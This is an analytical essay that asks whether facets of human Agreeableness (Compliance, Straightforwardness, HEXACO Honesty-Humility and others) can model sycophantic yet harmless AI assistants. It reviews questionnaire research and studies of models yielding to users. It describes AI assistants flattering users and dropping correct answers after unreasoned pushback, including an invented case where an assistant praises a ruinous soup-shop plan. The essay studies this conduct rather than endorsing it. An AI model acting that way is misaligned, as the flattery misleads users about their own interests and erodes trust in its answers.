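# Agreeableness facets in human personality as a model for sycophantic yet harmless AI assistants

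## The question and the terms it needs

Sycophancy in an AI assistant is the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Sycophantic assistants often still refuse to help with serious harm. In an invented example, a user asks an assistant what it thinks of a plan to remortgage the house and open a shop selling only chilled soup in a ski village of nine hundred people. The shop would need four hundred customers a day to break even. The assistant calls the plan bold and well thought out, and suggests names for a second branch. The user then complains about a rival café owner and asks which sedative would go unnoticed in the rival's coffee. The assistant refuses, and refuses again when the user objects that it was supportive a minute ago.

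The two replies could come from two dispositions or from one. If there are two, the assistant has an eagerness to please and a separate limit on the harm it will assist with, and developers could weaken the eagerness while leaving the limit alone. But a single disposition could produce the same transcript. Assistants learn partly from people who compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. If those people liked both encouragement and refusals to help drug someone, then the praise and the refusal both give raters what they approve of. Or perhaps the assistant gives way to users in general unless the danger is obvious, and an unwise soup shop poses no obvious danger.

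Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people for decades. Agreeableness is their name for a broad family of traits that includes kindness, cooperation and avoidance of conflict, and a person can be high on one of these traits and low on another. For example, someone who never contradicts colleagues in a meeting might still refuse to falsify an invoice. If an assistant's sycophancy resembles one narrow human trait and its refusals resemble another, then research on how those traits correlate might help predict what happens when developers train one of them away.

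### Sycophancy

In ordinary English, "sycophancy" implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and describe its modern sense as servile or insincere flattery to gain favour. Most AI researchers leave motive out of their definitions because they can observe a model's output but usually not any intent behind it. That is sensible, but it makes models harder to compare with people. Someone who praises the boss to get promoted and someone who does so for fear of quarrels may use the same words, but a psychologist would describe their personalities quite differently.

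Even without the motive, "sycophancy" covers many behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly as unwarranted agreement with users. The paper lists what researchers have measured under that name, including accepting false factual claims, taking the user's side in a personal conflict, supporting the user's politics, and failing to question the user's framing of a request for advice.

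*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to clarify the term. It reviews 70 papers and identifies two distinctions among them. One is whether the model is responding to the user's position (a claim, opinion or value) or to the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings). The other is whether it does so explicitly, by agreeing or praising outright, or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. Most of the papers, 44, cover explicit surrender on a checkable matter, as when a model drops a correct answer because the user objected. Twelve cover explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and only one covers implicit praise, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback.

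Two forms of sycophancy matter most for the comparison with human traits. Yielding is agreeing with or giving way to the user without good reason, and flattery is praising the user without warrant. The assistant in the invented exchange did both when it accepted a hopeless sales forecast and praised the person who made it, but a model could easily do only one.

The difference affects test results. Ye and colleagues point to two standard tests that give opposite rankings for Google's Gemini. SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers and counts how often it gives in, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in replies to people asking for advice, ranked it the least. The simpler explanation is that the tests measure different behaviours, though one of them could be faulty.

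The same researchers surveyed 106 experts to find out whether people in the field at least apply the word "sycophancy" in the same way. Every respondent had written at least one paper or preprint on sycophancy or a closely related topic, and 47 had papers in the review. Most were academics (84%), and most worked in the United States (68%), so the survey is weaker evidence of opinion inside AI companies or outside the English-speaking world. Each expert rated 24 short descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

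They hardly differed on the general questions. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and about 89% that its primary cause is preference learning, the training from human comparisons described above. About three quarters thought users prefer sycophantic replies.

The experts disagreed over which behaviours count as sycophantic. Averaged over all 106 experts, the ranking of the 24 behaviours was very stable (a reliability of .96, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only .18, so whether a reply is judged sycophantic depends a great deal on which expert judges it. Changing from a correct to an incorrect answer after pushback had the highest mean rating, 2.13, and unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored just 0.39, and deferential language 0.21. Mirroring the user's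 communication style and having a generally positive tone both scored below zero.

Experts rated behaviours concerning the user's position as similarly sycophantic whether they were explicit (mean 1.13) or implicit (1.20). For behaviours concerning the user as a person, they rated explicit ones as sycophantic (1.15) but were close to neutral about implicit ones (0.14). This result is a little fragile, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers recoded all negative ratings as zero. Still, it suggests that experts do not count warmth or tact in itself as sycophancy. They were also almost exactly neutral about a model moving from an incorrect to a correct answer after pushback, so they do not count every change of mind as sycophancy either.

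### Harmlessness

Harmlessness is an assistant's tendency to refuse or avoid giving serious help with harm. Early uses of the term were broader. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) wanted a harmless assistant to avoid offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, recognise disguised requests for such help, and take care with sensitive advice.

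A few months later Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Some workers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Others tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. Models that learned only from the helpfulness judgements were far easier to provoke than models that learned from both sets. So training a model to satisfy users was not enough to make it refuse harmful requests. This fits the idea of two dispositions but hardly proves it, because both sets of judgements were human preferences and one model learned from them together.

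The companies' current documents still include the idea, but in broader language. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public description of how its models should behave around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

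On a reading that broad, the praise for the soup shop was itself a failure of harmlessness, since somebody may lose a house over it. Some definitions of sycophancy also include harm. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) includes the severity of the consequences in its classification of sycophantic replies, and a California bill that Ye and colleagues discuss defines excessive sycophancy by its likely damage to the user's autonomy. In the expert survey, reflecting the user's stance even when it conflicts with ethical judgement ranked as the second most sycophantic behaviour. These concerns all matter, but defining sycophancy as harmful rules out a sycophantic yet harmless assistant from the start. The narrower meaning of harmlessness, not giving serious help with harm, is therefore the useful one for this question.

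### Agreeableness and its facets

The Big Five are five broad dimensions on which people's personalities differ: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood) and Openness to Experience. Researchers derived them from the everyday words people use to describe themselves and others, rather than from a theory (John et al., 2008). Each dimension is a continuous scale, and Noba's teaching text *Personality Traits* stresses that most people score somewhere in the middle. "An agreeable person" therefore means someone toward the upper end of the Agreeableness scale.

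Each of the Big Five traits is a domain, the broadest level of trait. Facets are the narrow traits within a domain, and aspects are an intermediate level, with two in each domain. The aspects of Agreeableness are Compassion (emotional concern for others) and Politeness (respect for others and restraint of aggressive or norm-breaking impulses).

The usual list of six Agreeableness facets comes from the NEO Personality Inventory, a commercial questionnaire. Costa, McCrae and Dye (1991) developed the scales in *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness*, using responses from 1,539 adults to choose the final items. Many studies use a free substitute that gives some of the facets different names. It is made from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of questionnaire statements. The sample statements below come from the 120-item version that Johnson (2014)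 describes in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*. "Reversed" means that agreeing with the statement lowers the score.

| NEO facet | IPIP name | What it covers | Everyday example of a high scorer | Sample IPIP statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust | Believing that others mean well | Lends a new neighbour the good ladder | "Trust what people say" |
| Straightforwardness | Morality | Being frank and sincere, and not manipulating others | Mentions the slipping clutch before the buyer asks | "Use others for my own ends" (reversed) |
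| Altruism | Altruism | Active concern for others and willingness to help | Gives up a Saturday to help a colleague move house | "Love to help others" |
| Compliance | Cooperation | Deferring to others and avoiding conflict | Lets a sibling pick the restaurant again to avoid a row | "Love a good fight" (reversed) |
| Modesty | Modesty | Being humble about oneself | Leaves the prize out of the conversation | "Boast about my virtues" (reversed) |
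| Tender-Mindedness | Sympathy | Being moved by other people's troubles | Feels upset for a stranger who has missed the last train | "Sympathize with the homeless" |

The compliance facet concerns how a person handles disagreement. The name is unfortunate here because AI researchers also use the word in an unrelated sense, saying that a model "complies" when it carries out a harmful request.

The IPIP names also need careful reading. All four Cooperation statements in the 120-item version are reversed, and they describe fighting, yelling, insulting people and getting back at them. A person can avoid all of these and still calmly tell a friend that the soup shop is a terrible idea. The four Morality statements likewise describe exploiting, cheating and obstructing others, while "Tell the truth" belongs to a facet of Conscientiousness. A high Cooperation score is therefore more direct evidence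 that someone isn't aggressive than that they give in, and a high Morality score is more direct evidence that they don't exploit others than that they are frank.

Psychologists also disagree about what Agreeableness includes. The six-factor HEXACO model, for example, places Modesty in a separate factor, Honesty-Humility, and defines Agreeableness more narrowly.

### Correlation, factor analysis and dissociation

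A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how far two measurements rise and fall together across a group. At 1 they follow a rising straight line exactly, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0 one tends to be high where the other is low. The NEO and IPIP facet scales, for example, are meant to measure nearly the same things. In a community sample of about 480 people, Johnson found that the four-item IPIP scales correlated with their NEO counterparts at .73 for Trust, .62 for Compliance and .54 for Straightforwardness. These correlations are below 1 partly because of measurement noise, since any four-item scale is imprecise. Correcting for noise raised the average across all thirty Big Five facets from .66 to .91.

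Even when two traits have a fairly strong correlation, many people score high on one and low on the other. If the traits correlate at .5 and both have bell-shaped distributions, we should expect about a third of the people in the upper half on one trait to be in the lower half on the other.

Factor analysis takes a table of correlations and looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for most of it. If people who love to help others also tend to sympathise with the homeless and tend not to cheat, one factor can represent all three tendencies. A loading is the strength of the link between a facet and a factor. Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, analysed answers from 320,128 American volunteers and estimated the loading of each of the six facets on a general Agreeableness factor. The loadings were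 .91 for Altruism, .78 for Sympathy, .64 for Cooperation, .63 for Morality, .42 for Trust and .13 for Modesty.

In a model of this kind, multiplying two loadings gives the correlation that the shared factor implies between the two facets:

Cooperation and Morality: .64 × .63 ≈ .40

Cooperation and Modesty: .64 × .13 ≈ .08

If the correlation is .40 and scores are bell-shaped, more than a third of the people in the upper half on Cooperation would be in the lower half on Morality. These figures are rough and depend on the method as well as on the people measured. The researchers called the fit of such models tolerable at best, and Modesty loaded on Agreeableness at .46 instead of .13 when they grouped all thirty facets into five factors without assigning them in advance.

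Factor analysis also has a limit that matters for AI. A factor summarises differences *between* people, but it does not show that each person has a single mechanism that makes them agreeable. The analysis also does not name or explain the factor. As Johnson notes, someone has to read the items and decide what it means.

Two traits or behaviours are dissociated when they vary separately, so that one can be high while the other is low. The soup shop and the sedative look like a dissociation between sycophancy and harmlessness, but a weak one, because they are a single case and the two requests differ in more than their type. A wish to drug somebody is much easier to recognise as bad than a sales forecast is. An assistant with one general habit of giving way, and a crude ability to detect obvious danger, would give way on the forecast but refuse to help with the sedative. Better evidence would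 come from requests that are equally easy to recognise as bad, or from many models, if a model's sycophancy did little to predict how often it assists with harm. An experiment that changed one behaviour without changing the other would be stronger still.

### Three claims about models and human traits

The idea that human Agreeableness can serve as a model for assistants contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

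The claim of resemblance is that sycophantic behaviour looks like what a person high or low on a particular facet would do. Yielding, for instance, might look like high Compliance, and flattery like low Straightforwardness. Comparing descriptions of the behaviour and the facets is enough to assess this claim, but a resemblance implies nothing about the inside of a model. The behaviour also need not match a single facet. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) propose in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* that several mixtures of traits could each produce sycophancy. One mixture combines a readiness to compromise with strong emotional attachment and a lack of curiosity.

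The covariation claim is that traits vary together in models as they do in people. Testing it requires a population, and it isn't obvious what that should be. Researchers can compare many models, or have one model play many characters and treat each character as a "person". The two methods could easily give different answers. A model that convincingly plays a kindly nurse and a ruthless lawyer may only have learned from its training text what people expect of nurses and lawyers.

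The claim of transfer is that training one trait up or down moves the others in the way expected from human correlations. Covariation does not establish this. Taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight does not make an adult taller. Similarly, two traits might go together across models because the same companies trained for both, and changing one in a single model might then leave the other unchanged. Transfer could also happen for reasons unrelated to human personality, for instance because two behaviours depend on overlapping training examples.

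Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) begin *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* with resemblance, writing that agreeable characteristics "map directly onto sycophantic behaviors". They then test covariation by having 13 small models play 275 characters, and find that more agreeable characters agreed with users more often in nine of the models. They also draw implications for alignment strategies, although they did not train any model to be more or less agreeable. They measured only four facets, leaving out Morality and Modesty, and combined them into one score, so their result cannot show whether the agreement went with the characters' deference or their kindness.

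That distinction would matter to anyone trying to fix the soup-shop problem. In people, the facets of Agreeableness mostly correlate positively. If transfer follows the same pattern, training an assistant to yield less could also make it a little less concerned for others and a little more willing to exploit them, and might weaken its refusals. If it doesn't, developers may be able to remove the yielding and keep the rest.

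## Questionnaire studies: how agreeableness divides

Questionnaire studies don't support dividing human Agreeableness into a deferential half (Compliance and Modesty) and a principled half (Altruism and Straightforwardness), though that split would suit developers. Psychologists have divided the domain in several ways, using different statements and samples. Depending on the method, Straightforwardness groups with Compliance, groups with Modesty or stands alone, but it doesn't pair with Altruism in any of the main schemes.

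### Six facets, each with something of its own

The six NEO facets began as an informed judgement about what agreeableness includes. According to *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness*, Costa, McCrae and Dye drew the distinctions from a review of earlier literature and tested them in pilot studies. They then used their sample of 1,539 adults to choose the final items and confirm the structure, and a second sample of 394 to check that the new scales correlated sensibly with other questionnaires.

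In *Domains and Facets* (1995), Costa and McCrae examined whether a facet scale is more than a short, noisy measure of Agreeableness as a whole. They found that each facet had variance of its own, meaning differences between people that the broad domains left unexplained. Judges who saw only which other measures correlated with a facet could identify most of the facets. This is decent evidence that Compliance and Altruism are different traits, but it doesn't show which facets go together.

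### Compassion and Politeness

DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, in *Between Facets and Domains* (2007), looked for a level of traits between the facets and the domain. Their main sample was 481 adults from the Eugene-Springfield area of Oregon who had completed both the 240-item NEO questionnaire and a 485-item inventory from the IPIP. The IPIP inventory mattered because its designers used a formula to spread its facets evenly over the vocabulary of personality, whereas the NEO's designers chose facets based on their reading of the literature. Together, the two questionnaires provided 15 facet scales for Agreeableness.

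To decide how many factors to keep, the researchers removed one component of the data at a time and checked how much correlation remained among the scales. For Agreeableness, the average squared correlation started at .175, fell to .044 after one component and .028 after two, and then began to rise, so they kept two factors, Compassion and Politeness. The split is real but modest, since the largest component accounts for about 44% of the variance in the 15 scales and the next largest for only 12%.

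Compassion and Politeness correlate at .54, so a facet that belonged entirely to Politeness would still correlate with Compassion. Compliance correlates at .71 with Politeness, which would by itself produce a correlation of about .38 (.71 × .54) with Compassion. The observed correlation is .35, so Compliance has no link to Compassion beyond what Politeness explains. The same is true of Straightforwardness (.67 with Politeness, .30 with Compassion) and Modesty (.44 and .22), although Modesty's link to Politeness is rather weak. Altruism correlates about equally with both factors, at .65 with Compassion and .64 with Politeness.

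DeYoung and colleagues checked whether the two factors could be an artefact of people's wish to look good. Most of the IPIP facets blend Agreeableness with another trait, and the blend can be flattering or unflattering. If people endorsed the flattering blends, those facets would cluster together and look like a factor. But the researchers found flattering and unflattering blends on both sides of the Agreeableness split. They also cite an earlier study of Canadian and German samples that found two genetic factors behind the NEO facets in each domain, and argue that social desirability cannot affect genes. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the people in the genetic study also described themselves, and a tendency to describe oneself favourably might be partly heritable.

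The researchers then wrote a ten-item scale for each aspect and tested the items on 480 undergraduates in Ontario. The finished scales correlate at .45 among the students and .43 in the Oregon sample. The Compassion items concern interest in other people, such as "Inquire about others' well-being". Some Politeness items describe deference ("Respect authority", "Hate to seem pushy"), while others, scored in reverse, describe exploiting people or feeling superior to them.

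Politeness is an awkward guide to assistants because in people it covers both a reluctance to seem pushy, which resembles the assistant's unwillingness to criticise the soup shop, and a reluctance to take advantage of others, which is closer to its refusal to help with the sedative. Politeness also goes with being less assertive (−.29 in Oregon and −.15 in Ontario), whereas people high in Compassion are, if anything, slightly more assertive than average (.10 and .22).

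### The HEXACO division

Like the Big Five, HEXACO comes from lexical studies, in which people rate themselves or others on a language's personality adjectives and researchers factor-analyse the ratings. The early English studies that produced the Big Five used fairly small sets of words, partly because computers could not handle more. When researchers later used larger sets in several languages, they repeatedly found six factors. *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, the website of the model's creators, lists a 2008 study covering English and 11 other languages.

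Lee and Ashton (2016), in *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100*, name the six factors as Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. Besides adding Honesty-Humility, the HEXACO model changes the contents of two of the other five factors. A quick temper counts towards Neuroticism in the Big Five but lowers HEXACO Agreeableness, and much of what the Big Five treats as sympathy moves to Emotionality. A person's scores on the two kinds of Agreeableness can therefore differ quite a lot. A meta-analysis cited in *Testing the equivalence of the aversive core of personality and a blend* (Horsten, Thielmann and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of .69 between them.

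The HEXACO model distinguishes Honesty-Humility from Agreeableness by the kind of cooperation involved. In a passage quoted in *Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement* (Denissen, Soto and colleagues, 2022), its developers say that people high in Honesty-Humility cooperate even when they could get away with exploiting someone, while people high in HEXACO Agreeableness cooperate even with someone who is exploiting them a little. For example, a café co-owner high in Honesty-Humility doesn't take money from the till, while one high in HEXACO Agreeableness keeps working cheerfully with a partner who takes a little.

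Ashton and Lee showed in 2005 that two NEO facets, Straightforwardness and Modesty, load only weakly on Agreeableness and are good markers of Honesty-Humility. DeYoung and colleagues suggested that the Politeness aspect of Agreeableness might account for this result without a sixth factor. HEXACO's proponents reply that the aspects have never emerged from a lexical study, because DeYoung and colleagues started from scales written to measure the Big Five.

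Later correlations suggest that Politeness overlaps with both Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness, as its mix of items would predict, and is not the same trait as Honesty-Humility. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017) report that Politeness correlates at .52 with Honesty-Humility and at .49 with HEXACO Agreeableness.

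### Five factors from 104 statements

Both of these schemes depend on the facet scales or adjectives the researchers started with. Crowe, Lynam and Miller (2018), in *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures*, worked with single statements instead. They gave 1,205 people (73% women, average age 35) 131 statements from 22 existing scales, including HEXACO ones, and analysed 104 of the statements. They began with a single factor and then allowed more, to see how the broad trait divided into narrower ones.

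They judged five factors the best description and named them Compassion, Morality, Trust, Affability and Modesty. This Compassion is a narrower trait than the aspect of the same name. Denissen and colleagues match the five to the NEO facets of Altruism, Straightforwardness, Trust, Compliance and Modesty, in that order. Tender-Mindedness has no factor of its own, and they attribute this to its items being more about attitudes.

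An analysis that started from individual statements recovered five of the six facets that Costa, McCrae and Dye had drawn up by judgement. This confirmation is not wholly independent, because some of the 104 statements came from scales written to measure those facets. But Crowe and colleagues also report that the narrow factors diverged significantly in how they related to outside variables, which would be surprising if all five measured the same trait.

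### Where the four facets fall

Compliance, Straightforwardness, Modesty and Altruism are separate facets of a single domain in the NEO scheme. The table shows where they fall in the other three schemes. The two numbers for each facet are its correlations with the Compassion and Politeness aspects.

| Facet | Aspects (Compassion, Politeness) | HEXACO | Five factors of Crowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
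| Compliance | Politeness (.35, .71) | HEXACO Agreeableness | Affability |
| Straightforwardness | Politeness (.30, .67) | Honesty-Humility, close to Sincerity | Morality |
| Modesty | Politeness, weakly (.22, .44) | Honesty-Humility, as Modesty | Modesty |
| Altruism | Both about equally (.65, .64) | A blend of Honesty-Humility, Emotionality and HEXACO Agreeableness | Compassion |

No column supports grouping Compliance and Modesty against Altruism and Straightforwardness. In the aspect model, Compliance and Straightforwardness have almost the same profile, and Altruism is the one that differs. *Interactions between donor Agreeableness and recipient characteristics in predicting charitable donation* (Yarkoni, Ashar and Wager, 2015) accordingly groups Straightforwardness, Compliance and Modesty as traits of politeness and acquiescence, and Altruism, Trust and Tender-Mindedness as traits of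 compassion. The grouping fails for a different reason in HEXACO, which places Modesty with Sincerity and separately from the tendency to give way.

Two other divisions have much better support. One separates concern for other people from the restraint and deference of Politeness. It appears in the aspect model, in the five factors of Crowe and colleagues and, less neatly, in HEXACO, whose Agreeableness factor largely lacks sympathy. Altruism is a poor marker of this division because it also contains a good deal of Politeness.

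The other division separates giving way from being honest and unassuming, and it matters most for telling yielding apart from flattery. HEXACO and the five-factor solution both make this division, while the aspect model does not. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because DeYoung and colleagues kept only two factors for the whole domain, too few to show every distinction.

Modesty's position is less certain. Its link to Politeness was weak in the Oregon data, and its link to Agreeableness in Kajonius and Johnson's much larger sample depended heavily on the method.

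### What a correlation leaves room for

The share of people who are high on one trait and low on another is easy to work out if scores on the two are jointly normal, which means that each has a bell-shaped distribution and that a scatter plot of the two forms a single oval cloud. For a correlation of r, the share of people above the median on both traits is:

1/4 + arcsin(r) / (2π)

The formula uses the arcsine in radians. It comes from stretching the oval cloud into a circle, which widens the corner containing the people above both medians from 90 degrees to 90 degrees plus arcsin(r). Their share is that angle divided by the full circle, or a quarter when there is no correlation.

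Zhao and colleagues measured the relevant traits in 340 people and found a correlation of .54 between Compassion and Politeness. Half of all people are above the median on Politeness, so subtracting those who are above it on both leaves those who are polite but less compassionate than most:

Above both medians: 0.25 + 0.570 / 6.283 ≈ 0.34

Above on Politeness, below on Compassion: 0.50 − 0.34 ≈ 0.16

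About 16% of people fit this description, against 25% if the traits were unrelated. Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness correlate at only .27 in the same sample:

Above both medians: 0.25 + 0.273 / 6.283 ≈ 0.29

Above on HEXACO Agreeableness, below on Honesty-Humility: 0.50 − 0.29 ≈ 0.21

About a fifth of people are more forgiving and accommodating than most but less honest and humble. The Politeness loadings of Compliance and Straightforwardness imply a correlation between the two facets of about .71 × .67 ≈ .48. With that correlation, the formula gives 17% for the share of people who are more compliant than most but less straightforward.

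However, someone just above one median and just below another is hardly a distinct type, and striking mismatches are uncommon. If "high" means the top quarter and "low" the bottom quarter, then under the same assumptions about 1.5% of people are high on Politeness and low on Compassion, and just under 4% are high on HEXACO Agreeableness and low on Honesty-Humility. If the traits were unrelated, each figure would be about 6%.

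Real scores also depart from the bell shape. In the Oregon sample, the average on both aspects was about 4.1 out of 5, so scores bunch towards the top, and someone below the median on Compassion may still describe themselves as fairly compassionate. Measurement noise matters less. Correcting the .54 correlation for the imperfect reliability of the two scales raises it to about .62, which lowers the 16% to about 14%.

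### Is Honesty-Humility part of Agreeableness?

Psychologists agree that honest, unassuming people also tend to be agreeable, but not on whether one broad trait is responsible. Lynam, Crowe, Vize and Miller argued in 2020 that one trait is, noting that no separate Honesty-Humility factor had appeared at any stage as the 104 statements were divided into narrower groups.

Ashton and Lee objected to the choice of statements. Factor analysis tends to find factors where there are many similar items, and the pool had plenty about compassion but only three about patience, a central part of HEXACO Agreeableness. With so few items on anger and even-temperedness, they argued, the HEXACO version of Agreeableness had no fair chance to emerge. *Measures Versus Constructs, Construct Sampling Versus Structure, and Big Versus Little Traits* (2020), a commentary on their defence of HEXACO, treats this as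 a general problem in psychological measurement, since the choice of questionnaire items affects the structure researchers find.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reanalysed the same answers in Replication Index's *The Structure of Agreeableness*, using a method that is less sensitive to how many statements cover each trait. He identified all four facets of Honesty-Humility. He also found nine narrow traits, and when he reduced them to two broad factors, these matched Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness and correlated at .41. He prefers to place Honesty-Humility under a general Agreeableness factor, but concedes that others could reasonably consider a correlation of .41 low enough to treat the two as separate traits. He also notes that the correlation may be too high, because people who think well of themselves tend to rate themselves favourably on every desirable trait.

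Denissen and colleagues wanted to add an Honesty-Humility scale to the BFI-2, a popular Big Five questionnaire whose Agreeableness items cover compassion, respectfulness and trust. For the first of three studies, they wrote 24 candidate items and tested them on 800 online volunteers. The resulting scale agreed well with existing measures of Honesty-Humility but overlapped too much with Agreeableness to be a separate domain, so they concluded that it worked best as another facet of Agreeableness. Ashton, Lee and a colleague had earlier found that HEXACO's own Honesty-Humility scale formed a separate factor from the BFI-2's Agreeableness facets. The results may differ because Denissen and colleagues wrote their items to fit the BFI-2.

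A similar dispute concerns the "Dark Factor", a tendency to pursue one's own gain at other people's expense and to hold beliefs that justify doing so. Hilbig, Moshagen, Zettler and their colleagues regard it as the common core of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. In 2020 they reported that it shared only about 40% of its variance with Agreeableness, and that it helped predict dishonest behaviour even after accounting for Agreeableness.

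Vize, Lynam and Miller replied that this measure of Agreeableness left out too much modesty and straightforwardness. Using the 104 statements instead, they found an overlap of around 80% and concluded that the Dark Factor was essentially low Agreeableness. Hilbig and colleagues responded in 2021 in "Agreeableness is dead. Long live Agreeableness?". They object that such a broad mixture is no longer the Agreeableness of the Big Five, whose dimensions are supposed to be nearly independent. For example, the mixture correlates at .57 with Conscientiousness.

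Horsten and colleagues, who include Hilbig, Moshagen and Zettler, then compared the broad mixture with the Dark Factor in 1,156 people in Germany, after registering their predictions. The two correlated at −.59, so they shared 35% of their variance. The Dark Factor predicted exploiting others and believing that success requires ruthlessness much better than the mixture did, while the mixture predicted warmth and sociability slightly better. The researchers also reanalysed the data behind the 80% figure with a statistical model that separates the general trait from narrower themes in the items, and the overlap fell to about 40%. These results are strong evidence against the claim that the two are equivalent, but they don't show that Honesty-Humility is separate from Agreeableness, because the study compared the Dark Factor with a mixture that already contained both.

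Part of the disagreement is about how broadly to define Agreeableness. Ashton and Lee themselves wrote in 2001 that researchers who want unrelated factors may prefer to treat honesty as an outlying part of a very broad Agreeableness. The choice of definition makes little difference to the question of assistants. Schimmack's correlation of .41 implies that about 18% of people are above the median on HEXACO Agreeableness and below it on Honesty-Humility, compared with 21% at a correlation of .27. In both cases, accommodating people are somewhat more honest on average, but many of them are less honest than most people.

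*Two, Five, Six, Eight (Thousand)* (2020) proposes ending the argument over the number of personality factors and choosing a model that coherently represents the traits a study needs. By that standard, a single Agreeableness score is a poor choice for studying sycophancy because it combines giving way to others with being honest. HEXACO measures the two separately, as do the NEO facets when researchers report them individually.

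### What self-reports can miss

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing themselves. Yarkoni and colleagues mention a long-standing debate over how far self-reported Agreeableness reflects a wish to make a good impression. Such a wish would raise scores for kindness, honesty and modesty together, making the facets look more closely related than they are.

People low in straightforwardness, the trait that matters most for flattery, are also likely to misreport it on a questionnaire, because those who flatter and manipulate others have every reason to deny doing so. Ratings by friends or relatives help, but a skilled flatterer may have fooled them as well.

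The samples are narrow too. The Oregon group was 97% White and consisted of homeowners willing to fill in questionnaires for years, and the participants in Crowe and colleagues' study were 84% White. The lexical studies behind HEXACO cover more languages but still rely on adjective ratings.

Finally, respondents rate statements about what they are generally like. These statements seldom describe situations where two traits conflict, such as when a friend wants help with something cruel and refusing would cause an argument. Someone can sincerely report that they hate arguments and never take advantage of anyone without having had to choose between the two. Horsten and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their study, which did not measure consequential behaviour.

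## Which human traits sycophantic behaviour matches

Besides questionnaires, psychologists publish descriptions of how people at each end of a scale behave, which are easy to compare with how assistants behave. The most useful are by HEXACO's creators, Lee and Ashton. On *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, they write that people low in Sincerity will "flatter others or pretend to like them in order to obtain favors". People high in Flexibility avoid arguments and "accommodate others' suggestions, even when these may be unreasonable".

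In the HEXACO model, flattery is covered by Sincerity, a facet of Honesty-Humility, while yielding is covered by Flexibility, a facet of Agreeableness. Only the Sincerity description includes a purpose. An assistant could fit the Flexibility description without wanting anything, but it is less clear what it would be trying to get by flattering someone.

### Five behaviours and the scales they resemble

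Sycophantic behaviour has its clearest human counterpart when a user objects without giving a reason and the assistant replaces its correct answer with a wrong one. This matches the human tendency to accommodate unreasonable suggestions almost exactly. The Compliance facet is also a reasonable match, although its IPIP statements are mostly about not fighting or insulting people.

However, people go along with others for different reasons. In 1955 the social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished wanting to be accepted from taking other people's judgement as good evidence. Someone who goes along for the second reason is relying on others' judgement rather than avoiding an argument, so they are closer to the high end of Trust, the facet measured by "Trust what people say".

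Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* whether models yield specifically to the user. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

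The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. Someone who gives way to avoid a quarrel has little reason to do so if the other person will never find out, so this yielding looks more like gullibility than conflict avoidance. The test isn't decisive, because in both cases the models were told that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have removed most of the incentive to please anyone. A model might also yield in private out of a habit it acquired when others could see its answers.

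Unwarranted praise is harder to explain as giving way, because it can happen without a disagreement. The user with the soup shop had only asked for an opinion. High Flexibility might stop an assistant from arguing with the plan, and high Gentleness, another facet of HEXACO Agreeableness, might soften its verdict. Neither facet would make the assistant call the plan bold and well thought out. Of the 25 facet descriptions on the HEXACO site, only the one for Sincerity mentions flattery.

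Withholding criticism most closely matches Gentleness, whose high scorers are "reluctant to judge others harshly". An assistant can withhold criticism without saying anything false, for example by talking about soup kettles and leaving out the four hundred customers a day.

The assistant could also leave them out because it never did the sum. In a person, that would suggest low Perfectionism (checking carefully for mistakes) or low Prudence (thinking before acting), which are facets of Conscientiousness and have nothing to do with being nice. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) proposes three modes of sycophancy built from HEXACO facets, two of which include low Prudence. A transcript alone often won't show whether an omission was tactful or careless.

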